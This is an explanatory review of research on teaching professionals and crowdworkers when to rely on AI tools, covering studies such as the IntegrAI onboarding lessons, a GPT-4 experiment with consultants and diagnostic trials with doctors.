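Cai and colleagues recommend building refreshers into the everyday workflow, so that users see the information when they need it. With this rule, the pathologist could first enter their own impression, and the software could show a reminder only if they were hesitating between groups 1 and 2 and the model had predicted group 1. A reminder every time the model predicted group 1 would be easier to build, but it might lead some pathologists who were rightly confident of group 2 to change their answer.

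### Explaining why a tool makes mistakes

To prepare pathologists for the model's stranger errors, the deck also explained that the model learns to associate visual patterns with diseases and has never been taught biology. It added that remembering this may help users make sense of obvious errors.

Explanations of this kind can also lead people to rely on a tool too much. In a set of experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students at Cameron University to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. With the explanation, they trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

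The explanation therefore helped students who had a good aid and misled those who had a poor one. This is understandable, because users can't tell from the reason for a mistake how often it happens, and the reason may even make each new error seem excusable. To judge advice, they also need to know how common the errors are and in which cases they occur. The warning about artefacts comes closer to providing this information than the general remark about visual patterns.

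The students had no professional experience of the task. A pathologist can compare a highlighted patch of tissue with thousands of others they have seen, so a reassuring explanation might affect them less. Cai and colleagues didn't test this, and we would expect comments such as "my trust would have been lower without the tutorial" whether or not the extra trust was deserved.

### A tutorial on asking better questions

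The quality of a chatbot's advice depends partly on what the user types. A tutorial can therefore improve decisions by helping users get better advice, even if they become no better at judging that advice.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, gave a tutorial of at most ten minutes to nine radiology residents in Munich, who were doctors in specialist training with less than six months' experience of brain imaging. Each resident reviewed three sets of ten difficult brain scans and named up to three possible diagnoses per scan. They used an ordinary web search for one set, a search engine based on a language model for the next, and the same search engine after the tutorial for the last.

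| | Web search | Language model, before tutorial | Language model, after tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three named | 32.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| Answers given with high confidence | 18% | 31% | 54% |

The tutorial advised residents to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its location, and to include only relevant medical history. It warned them against loaded terms such as "juxtacortical", which describes a location near the brain's surface but is so strongly associated with multiple sclerosis that it can bias the answer. Residents also received a template for their questions. Before the tutorial, 65% of their queries were strings of keywords like those used in a search engine, while afterwards 95% were full instructions.

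The tutorial didn't teach residents when to reject an answer. Kim and colleagues write that users should be warned about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and encouraged to form their own opinion first, but the tutorial's script does neither. Hallucinations appeared in 4.6% of queries before the tutorial and 5.7% after it. The study didn't measure how often residents accepted wrong suggestions. Residents' confidence rose along with their accuracy, but the published figures don't show whether they became more confident in their correct answers or in all of them.

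It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the tutorial, since some may have come from practice. The session with the tutorial always came last, after residents had read 20 scans for the study, ten of them with the tool. Easier cases can be ruled out as an explanation, because the researchers rotated the sets of scans so that each was used equally often in every condition.

An earlier study by the same group, *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, adds to this doubt. Its six residents had no tutorial, but they could try the tool beforehand and saw an example of a good question. They were right in 61.4% of cases, about the same as the later group after its tutorial. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different residents and only some of the same scans, but it suggests that a few minutes of trying the tool and seeing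 an example of a good question might achieve much of what the tutorial did.

The earlier study also helps to explain why better questions matter so much. When the model suggested the correct diagnosis, residents gave it as their answer in 60 of 73 cases. People who usually recognise good advice will benefit from getting more of it, but this result doesn't show how they respond to a convincing wrong answer.

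### Correcting people's view of their own skill

Cai's team found that pathologists needed to know their own weaknesses before they could use the model's strengths. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a more general version of this idea on 249 crowdworkers. It examined the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Someone who overrates their ability may reject advice they need.

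The participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's advice. The advice was right on two-thirds of the questions in the main part of the experiment. Participants did six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right. Half of them received a tutorial during the practice questions, which showed them the correct answer and explained any mistake. The other half did the same four questions without feedback.

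The tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or appropriate reliance on the last six questions. The researchers then looked separately at people who had received the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first six questions. The table shows RAIR (how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice) and RSR (how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice).

| | Underestimated themselves: before | After | Overestimated themselves: before | After |
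|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| RAIR | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |

The 50 people who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, but none of the changes met the study's threshold for significance, which was stricter than usual because the researchers were testing several hypotheses. The 37 who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse on the first three measures. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made them overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes put them off its advice. The AI did look worse in the tutorial than it was, because its advice was wrong on two of the four practice questions. But if that had put these people off, they should have switched to the AI's answer less often. Instead, they switched just as often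 as before but got worse at choosing when to do it.

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. The researchers sorted people by comparing their estimates with their scores on only six questions. Someone who made a few lucky choices would score higher than they expected and be classed as underestimating themselves, while someone unlucky would be classed as overestimating. Luck would tend to even out on the next six questions, so the first group would get worse and the second would get better, even without a tutorial. Both groups did move towards the average accuracy of all participants, which was 57%. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement in people's estimates of their own scores, which were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it.

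Among participants who underestimated themselves, the paper doesn't compare those who had the tutorial with those who didn't. If both groups got worse by the same amount, the tutorial was harmless. The paper's claims that the tutorial misled some people and helped others are therefore possible but unproven.

Four logic questions also give people little basis for judging their own ability. The pathologists' rule was based on a measured comparison of the model's performance with that of pathologists, and it identified a specific error they tended to make. People can probably act on such a rule more easily than on feedback that their overall ability is higher or lower than they had thought. *Knowing About Knowing* recommends that tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI, which the pathologists' deck tried to do.

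### Practice with and without an answer key

Feedback seems to be important. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had repeated conversations with an AI adviser adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only if they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Practice cases in a tutorial should therefore come with answers, particularly if users don't already know the subject well. The logic experiment did provide answers and still found no clear overall benefit, so a few practice cases with feedback may not be enough.

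In some professions, nobody can supply the answers. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a social worker has to decide whether the agency should investigate. A model might predict whether the child will later be taken into care, which is a slightly different question. The worker may also have read an account of the family's situation that the model never received. If the two disagree, later events may not show which judgment was right.

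Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose that training in such cases should instead aim for critical use, which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, novices got quick, low-stakes practice at screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI model. They came to disagree with the model in patterns resembling those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they used the written accounts of each case, which weren't available to the model, to decide when to rely on its predictions.

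This is encouraging, because a person with relevant information that the model lacks, such as a pathologist who knows a patient's history, has a good reason to override it. But agreeing with experienced workers doesn't make novices right. If those workers share a bias or misunderstand the tool, novices who learn to imitate their pattern of disagreement will do the same. Misunderstanding is a real possibility. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff have used a screening model since 2016, researchers found that workers had had little or no opportunity to learn about it, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022).

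## Can lessons on a tool's weak spots be generated from data?

Engineers and pathologists needed a long collaboration to find a single useful rule for a prostate cancer tool. A computer might do similar work faster. It could search records of past decisions for the kinds of case where people rely on a tool too much or too little, describe each kind in words, and turn each description into a lesson for new users.

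### Lessons that users write themselves

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) automated the choice of teaching examples but left users to work out what each one meant.

The researchers assume that a person facing a new case remembers similar cases from the lessons and does what worked there, or falls back on habit if nothing similar comes to mind. Their program picks the example that would prevent the most errors, then the next best, and so on. They prove that this method achieves at least 63% of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. If untaught users made 30 errors per 100 cases and the best set cut that to 10, the program's set would cut it to about 17 at worst. The proof assumes that people generalise from each example exactly as far as they should.

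The researchers had 150 crowdworkers answer questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, they could give their own answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always wrong on some topics, such as plants, and always right on others, such as politics. One group of 50 worked through nine selected questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, the ten most telling words from similar questions, and two contrasting examples that showed where the lesson stopped applying. They then wrote the lesson in their own words. Their notes stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions.

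Of the 50 people in the group, 25 wrote accurate lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the form of the question instead of its topic. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second group of 50, who learned from examples chosen by an older method, only 14 wrote accurate lessons. A third group had no lessons.

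The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| | Accurate lessons (25) | Other lessons (25) | All taught (50) | Untaught (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 62.8 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score when they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score when they let the AI answer | 53.4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Questions left to the AI | 53% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

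People who wrote accurate lessons scored nine points higher overall, a statistically significant difference. But even with the right rules in front of them, they were hardly better than chance at choosing which questions to hand to the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed questions over at random would get about 47% of those right. People with accurate lessons got 53.4%, with a margin of error of 6.7 points.

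Most of their lead came from the questions they answered themselves. They may have kept the right questions for themselves, or they may have been more careful readers, who would write better lessons and give better answers. The same doubt applies to the pathologists who remembered their tutorial's rule.

Taught and untaught people scored almost the same overall, but the comparison was uneven because only the untaught people saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught people had to decide based on their lessons alone.

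### How IntegrAI finds a weak spot

Half the users had drawn the wrong lesson, so the obvious next step was to have a computer write the lesson for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called IntegrAI that does this. Its main example is the simple task of deciding whether a blurred photo taken from a car shows a traffic light.

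IntegrAI requires data on how well people perform without the AI and how they already use it. The team had 25 crowdworkers judge photos alone and then with the AI's answer visible, and counted pressing a "Use AI Answer" button as reliance. This produced data on 400 photos. A statistical model estimated what people would have done with the remaining thousands, so most of the human behaviour data that IntegrAI learned from was predicted.

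The system next converts each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pictures have similar lists. It can then treat photos as points in space and search for regions, each consisting of a central point and everything within a certain distance of it. Every region comes with a rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". The search looks for the region and rule with the largest gain:

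$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \Big[\, \ell(y_i, \text{decision by habit}) - \ell(y_i, \text{decision under the rule}) \,\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the region, $y_i$ is the correct answer for case $i$, and the loss $\ell$ is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The gain is therefore the number of errors the rule would prevent.

Suppose a region contains 100 photos. People working alone are right on 85% of them, the AI is right on 60%, and people currently use the AI's answer for 40 of them. If they choose those 40 at random, they make 16 errors with the AI and 9 without it, for a total of 25. If they followed the rule "ignore the AI", they would make 15, so the gain is 10. If they already ignored the AI on such photos, the gain would be zero and IntegrAI would not generate a lesson about them. A method that looked only for the AI's errors would not distinguish these two cases.

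Besides looking for a large gain, IntegrAI limits the size and consistency of the regions it teaches. In one of the team's tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, because people would rarely encounter a smaller one and a larger one would probably be too varied to describe. The same choice also had to be best in at least 80% of the region's cases, because otherwise the lesson would often mislead people.

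IntegrAI counts "use the AI" as the best choice only when the AI is right and the person is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, it counts "ignore the AI". Applied strictly, the 80% limit would therefore allow a "use the AI" lesson only in regions where the AI is right and the person is wrong in four out of five cases. Users could miss out on lessons about regions where the AI has a clear but smaller advantage.

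IntegrAI adds regions one at a time. If a case belongs to several regions, people follow the rule that most of those regions share. If it belongs to none, they carry on as before.

### Putting a region into words

The region is still only a set of points, which people can't learn, so it has to be described in words. IntegrAI gives a language model short captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and prompts it for a sentence that separates them. It then finds the case outside the region that best fits the sentence and the case inside that fits it worst, adds these counterexamples to the lists, and prompts the model for a new sentence.

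Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of photos that show highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search for counterexamples then found a photo outside the region, of a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description had become "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night", in various weather conditions.

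Cases from outside the region greatly affect how precisely the language model describes it. For a set of pictures that all contained an apple, the model wrote "fruit" when given only that set and "apple" when also given other pictures.

### The card and the lessons

Before the lessons, users practise the task alone and read what the team calls a human-AI card, which resembles the model cards that developers publish about their systems. The card lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and training goal, and the average accuracy of the AI and of people. It also describes kinds of cases where the AI does better or worse than usual.

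The card for the traffic-light task gave the AI's accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. It also broke down the AI's accuracy by the number of traffic lights in the photo, with 90% for more than five, 62% for one to four, and 86% for none. These last three figures are hard to use because someone looking at a blurred photo doesn't know how many traffic lights it contains, and so can't tell which figure applies. Pathologists had the same trouble with accuracy figures broken down by a cancer's true grade.

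Each lesson covers one region. The user judges a photo from that region with the AI's answer shown, then learns whether they and the AI were right. After that, they see the description of the region, the recommended rule, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of similar photos. At the end, the program repeats the lessons the user got wrong.

### Two experiments, two results

The team tested IntegrAI on traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, from anatomy to marketing. The AI for the exam questions was GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The participants were crowdworkers, with 50 in each group in the traffic-light experiment. Each person judged 20 photos or answered 15 questions per condition. Some also received live recommendations, messages beside the AI's answer that repeated the rule whenever a case fell into a known region.

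| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: used the AI's answer | Exam questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% |

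In the traffic light task, people who took the lessons scored 5.4 points higher than people who had the AI but no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also scored higher than both people working alone and the AI working alone, which is rare in studies of this kind.

The lessons made no detectable difference on exam questions, but the margin of error is nearly five points either way, so they may have helped or harmed modestly. Mozannar and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The AI was 20 points better than people, and its short explanations sometimes included signs of uncertainty, so users could already tell when to be careful. People who got live recommendations without lessons scored about five points lower than people who got neither, and took six seconds longer per question. The drop in score was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10).

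In the traffic-light task, live recommendations increased use of the AI among people who had taken the lessons. They pressed the button for about a quarter of the photos without recommendations and for two-thirds with them, but their accuracy was 2.7 points lower with recommendations.

Every group saw the human-AI card, so neither experiment tested the card's effect. The team suggests the card may explain why people with the AI did at least as well as people alone or the AI alone. That result held for the exam questions, but on traffic lights, people with the card and the AI scored slightly below both people alone and the AI alone.

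### What helped people spot traffic lights?

Several details in the paper make it less certain that people improved because they had learned where the AI was weak.

The team gave another 50 people a simpler kind of practice, in which they judged photos from regions that an older method had found and got feedback, but never saw a description, a rule or a gallery. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than people without lessons. The team takes this as evidence that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the gain. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, and with about 50 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The lessons also differed in several ways at once, so even if the gap were real, we couldn't tell which part of IntegrAI had helped.

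The descriptions are the weakest part. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) says a good description should be actionable, simple and significant, meaning that users can act on it, remember it and expect it to matter. IntegrAI's ten descriptions for the experiment are far vaguer than the night-time highway example. One covers city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits most photos taken from a car, and several others overlap with it. Seven of the ten mention traffic lights, which users were trying to detect. It is hard to see how anyone could have used the descriptions to decide which region a new photo fell into.

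The regions may also have been inaccurate. In a separate test, the team simulated an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether IntegrAI could recover them. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance, IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the road photos and 0.17 on the exam questions. Older methods scored at most 0.05 and 0.11. IntegrAI was worse at finding known regions in the road photos, where its lessons had worked, than in the exam questions, where they hadn't.

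Another simulation estimated how much such rules could help. It assumed that people were right on 80% of road photos of every kind and followed ten of IntegrAI's rules perfectly. Their accuracy rose to 82.2%, a gain of about two points. The real participants surely followed the rules less than perfectly, yet they scored four points higher than people working alone. Real people's errors probably cluster more in certain kinds of photos than the simulated errors did, which would give the rules more to correct. Luck may also explain some of the difference.

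The result still has some value, because people who took the lessons made better decisions than people who had the AI without them. But the gain might have come from practice with feedback, the galleries of examples, a general reminder to think about the AI's limits, or chance. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start. It also doesn't report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the lessons reduced over-reliance, under-reliance or both.

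### Why did the exam lessons fail?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates three possible reasons why the lessons about the language model did not work: there were no weak spots to teach, IntegrAI described them badly, or accuracy was the wrong measure of success.

To decide whether a weak spot is worth teaching, they use two figures:

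$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors of this kind}}{\text{all the model's errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors of this kind}}{\text{right answers of this kind}}$$

A topic with low coverage rarely matters, and users would usually do well to accept the model's answer on a topic with a low error ratio. The team counted a topic as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one in three questions wrong.

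The topics that passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 included all five mathematics subjects of the exam and two health subjects. Those two health subjects accounted for 37% of its errors on health questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five teachable topics that covered 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o, a newer and better model, had only one, which covered 11%. A lesson on GPT-4o would be easier to remember, but it would leave users unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors on these problems.

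IntegrAI was only moderately good at naming these topics. A language model graded its descriptions from 1 (no match with the known topic) to 5 (a perfect match), and the averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.3. The researchers say a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. For abstract algebra, for example, IntegrAI wrote of "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". Simply showing a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages from 2.2 to 4.5.

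The team then repeated the exam experiment, but had 20 participants say whether they would use the AI for each question instead of answering it, both before and after learning IntegrAI's original descriptions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the lessons had taught people something that had not shown up in the accuracy scores. This is plausible, because someone who rightly distrusts the AI on a statistics question may still be unable to answer it.

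The evidence is weaker than it looks because there was no comparison group and participants saw the same questions both times. The researchers also included questions that matched none of the descriptions, where participants were supposed to recognise that no lesson applied. Participants scored 0% on these before the lessons, when they had no descriptions to compare them with, and 63% afterwards, so much of the average gain may have come from these questions.

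A lesson can improve people's judgement in one subject and worsen it in another. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, where the AI was weak. The lessons had told people that the AI was good at sociology, and they seem to have assumed that this vague description covered moral scenarios too. After the lessons they over-relied on the AI, expecting it to fail on only three of the moral questions, down from 16 before.

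The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The team first piloted the study with six crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions, it believed only two had understood the task. Other experiments in this field also use crowdworkers, so some of their weak results may reflect inattention rather than bad lessons.

### What the method needs

IntegrAI can't calculate a gain without the right answer to each case, and its lessons can be no better than those answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much a measured gain can depend on them. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. When their answers were scored against the labels in a public database, the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a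 significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and found 23 of them too ambiguous to judge. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

Developers had trained the AI on labels from the same database, so it may have learned the database's mistakes. A student who copied such a mistake would have scored a point, and a program searching for regions would have recommended "use the AI" there. The panel's grades can also be doubted, because its members often disagreed before discussing the cases.

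The method also needs people and the AI to have different weaknesses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals check which cases clinicians and language models both get wrong. It points out that in breast screening, the lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Where both fail, advice to use or ignore the AI doesn't help much. Hospitals would have to repeat the check after every change to the model, and lessons about the old model's weak spots could also go out of date.

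Finally, people must be able to name the weak spots. The 2021 experiment used a simulated AI for this reason. The researchers had first examined a real question-answering model, one of the best available for the task, and found only a few small regions of error. The model had noticeable trouble with one group of questions, but the researchers read them and could see no common theme.

### Experts and open-ended questions

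No published experiment appears to have taught professionals a tool's weak spots with lessons generated this way. One of the closest studies with experts, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested how AI assistance and performance feedback affect radiologists who look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. According to the paper, experiments with experts remain rare because the work is complex and realistic conditions are hard to create.

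Cost is one obstacle, because IntegrAI needs many decisions that people made alone and many that they made with the tool, on cases with known answers. Crowdworkers judged 20 photos for three dollars, but radiologists' time is expensive. Skipping this data collection would be risky. In simulations for the 2021 paper, users who had learned from 30 examples were 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. The gap hardly changed, at 6.9 points, when the program lacked information on users' existing habits of relying on the AI, but it grew to 13.5 without information on which cases users could handle by themselves. That is not far from the 16.7 points for users with no lessons. A vendor that generated lessons from crowdworkers' errors, or from the AI's errors alone, could therefore teach a specialist very little.

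Crowdworkers had to match blurred photos to phrases about "various" streets, whereas a pathologist would know exactly what a description such as "crushed tissue samples" meant and could recognise these samples at a glance. Lessons might therefore work better for professionals if the descriptions used the categories of their field, but this needs testing.

Language models add another difficulty because people use them for open-ended requests with no answer key. *EvalTree* (2025) produces "weakness profiles", which list in plain words the capabilities a language model is weak at, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The profiles are meant to show where a model fails and how to improve it, but they require a benchmark with the model's answers already scored.

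Conversations with real users are a poor substitute for scored answers. Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 of them in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* and found that in 79% of the AI's failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. A program that learned from complaints and corrections would miss most of the weak spots, especially the errors that users fail to notice, which they most need to learn about.

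The same study sorted these unnoticed failures into eight types. When the researchers replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three newer models, failures became much less common, but most were still invisible and the mix of types seemed stable. Lessons about types of failure might therefore stay useful longer than lessons about topics, which can become outdated when a new model handles the topic well. Potts and Sudhof intended their types for monitoring AI products and did not test them as lessons for users.

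## Does general training in AI protect professionals from its mistakes?

General training in AI explains how language models work, how to write prompts (the instructions a user types) and how to check the output. It ought to stay useful for longer than lessons about one tool's weak spots, and one course can cover every chatbot an employee might use. Many governments count on this kind of training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training in a system's capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce automation bias.

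Teaching people to write better prompts helps them get more right answers from an AI tool, whereas teaching them where the tool fails should help them reject its wrong ones. In the first section's invented example, before any onboarding, the professional accepts 75% of the tool's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and makes 82.4 correct decisions in 100. Suppose a prompting course raises the tool's accuracy from 80% to 88% and the professional judges its answers exactly as before. They now make 86.4 correct decisions in 100, but they still accept 40% of the wrong answers. On a task where better prompts don't help, the course gives them no protection.

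### Consultants and a misleading business case

The largest test of such training with professionals took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, since published in the journal Organization Science, reports the results for 758 BCG consultants, most of them early in their careers. The "jagged frontier" is the paper's term for the uneven abilities of AI, which may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

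In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants advised the head of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results that looked complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would get it wrong if a user just gave it the question and the files. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting of about 30 minutes. Good performance could count towards a consultant's annual bonus.

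| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it. The group given the overview did 11 points worse than the other GPT-4 group, but the paper's own tests of that gap give p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A rough 95% interval runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to about 22 points against it. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the overview made people worse at the task, but there is no sign that it protected them.

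The results also give a minimum figure for over-reliance. Assignment was random, so about 84 in 100 of those who took the overview would have solved the case without AI. Only 60 in 100 solved it with GPT-4, which means that at least 24 in 100 got a case wrong that they would have solved without it.

The overview's clearest effect in this half of the experiment was on speed. Consultants who took it finished almost five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 without it, a statistically significant difference. They may have prompted more efficiently or spent less time comparing GPT-4's answer with the interview notes.

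A manager reading the finished recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. The graders who rated coherence didn't know the correct answer, and they gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher.

The other 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and planned its launch, a task that suited GPT-4. Graders gave their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. The additional gain from the overview is small but statistically significant (p = 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the analysis).

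### Why didn't the warning work?

The overview covered GPT-4's limits as well as how to use it, so a lack of warnings does not explain the result. The journal article calls it a "prompt engineering overview" and describes videos and documents about effective use, but BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), also describes the warnings. The trainers told the consultants in the clothing experiment about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning, and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on a similar case that they had just solved alone.

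Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. This would fit the results, but it is a guess.

The warning may also have been too general to act on. Consultants were told that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning, but not that it would miss the importance of the interview notes in this case. To check a particular answer, they would have had to analyse the brands themselves, which was the work they were using GPT-4 to avoid. Many participants also told the researchers that they had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing, which gave them less reason to check it.

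The pathologists' rule about grade groups was far more specific. An equivalent for consultants might be "GPT-4 tends to follow the spreadsheet even when the interviews contradict it, so read the interviews before you accept its answer." Nobody tested a warning like this. Someone would first have had to discover the weakness, and a general course can't include a warning for every task its students will face.

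The practice session could have made matters worse. In the experiments with repeated conversations described earlier, people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they learned the correct answers. A consultant who saw GPT-4 write a fluent answer to the practice case, without learning whether it was right, might have trusted it more as a result.

This evidence comes from a single misleading task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks in their work, or whether training does more good than harm over a normal week.

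### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A course longer than half an hour might work better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to graded the answers, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence cited and sensible next steps.

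| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

These averages understate how badly the doctors did on the cases with flawed advice, because three of their six cases came with sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they must have averaged about 62% on the three with errors, 23 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

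Doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to its mistakes. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as many points, or they might have lost the same number, in which case the training didn't protect against errors.

The 14-point difference also combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored the recommendation would have lacked that help and might have scored lower for this reason alone, without any automation bias. Measuring the two effects separately would require a third group of doctors with no AI.

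### Is it the training or the access?

The same research group ran another trial that did include doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models worked through up to six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional sources scored 42.6%. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the model was ChatGPT-4o, and the doctors needed at least 10 hours of training in using it, prompting it and evaluating its output.

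The low score without AI makes the other trial's lack of a no-AI group look more important. If those doctors would also have scored in the forties on their own, even their estimated 62% on the flawed cases was an improvement. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and may have used different cases.

According to the published summary of the with-and-without trial, the result underscores the "critical need for AI education". The result doesn't support that, because both groups had received the training and the difference between them comes from access to the model.

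An earlier American trial seems to fill the gap. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 doctors access to GPT-4 at the end of 2023 without training them to use it, while 25 others used conventional sources. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

| | American doctors, no training | Pakistani doctors, trained |
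|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | ChatGPT-4o |
| Doctors without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Doctors with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Model alone | 92% | about 83% |

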